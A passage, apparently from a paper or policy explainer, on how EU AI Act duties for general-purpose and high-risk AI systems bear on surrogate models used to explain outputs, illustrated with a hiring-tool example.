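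Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers must document the model and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. For models with "systemic risk", they must also test for such risks and reduce them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk process to covered models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

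None of these duties mentions surrogates or requires a minimum fidelity, but some could affect surrogates indirectly. Where applicable, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe features that help explain its output. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A company could use a surrogate to produce these explanations, and the Act does not specify how closely, or on which inputs, the surrogate must match the system. But providers can be fined for giving authorities misleading information in reply to a request, so an unqualified claim of faithfulness in such a reply could be a legal risk if the evidence covered only a few kinds of input.

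A small update that leaves the system's purpose and compliance unchanged is not legally a substantial modification. If it changes the network, though, the surrogate's builder still has to check again that the surrogate matches the network, as after any retraining.

Suppose a company turns a closed chatbot into a hiring tool. It becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it cannot inspect the underlying model. If it studies an open model instead, agreement between the two models on BoolQ is almost no evidence that they agree on job applications. The company would have to compare them on applications like those it expects to receive, and test whether the same parts of an application raise or lower the score in both.
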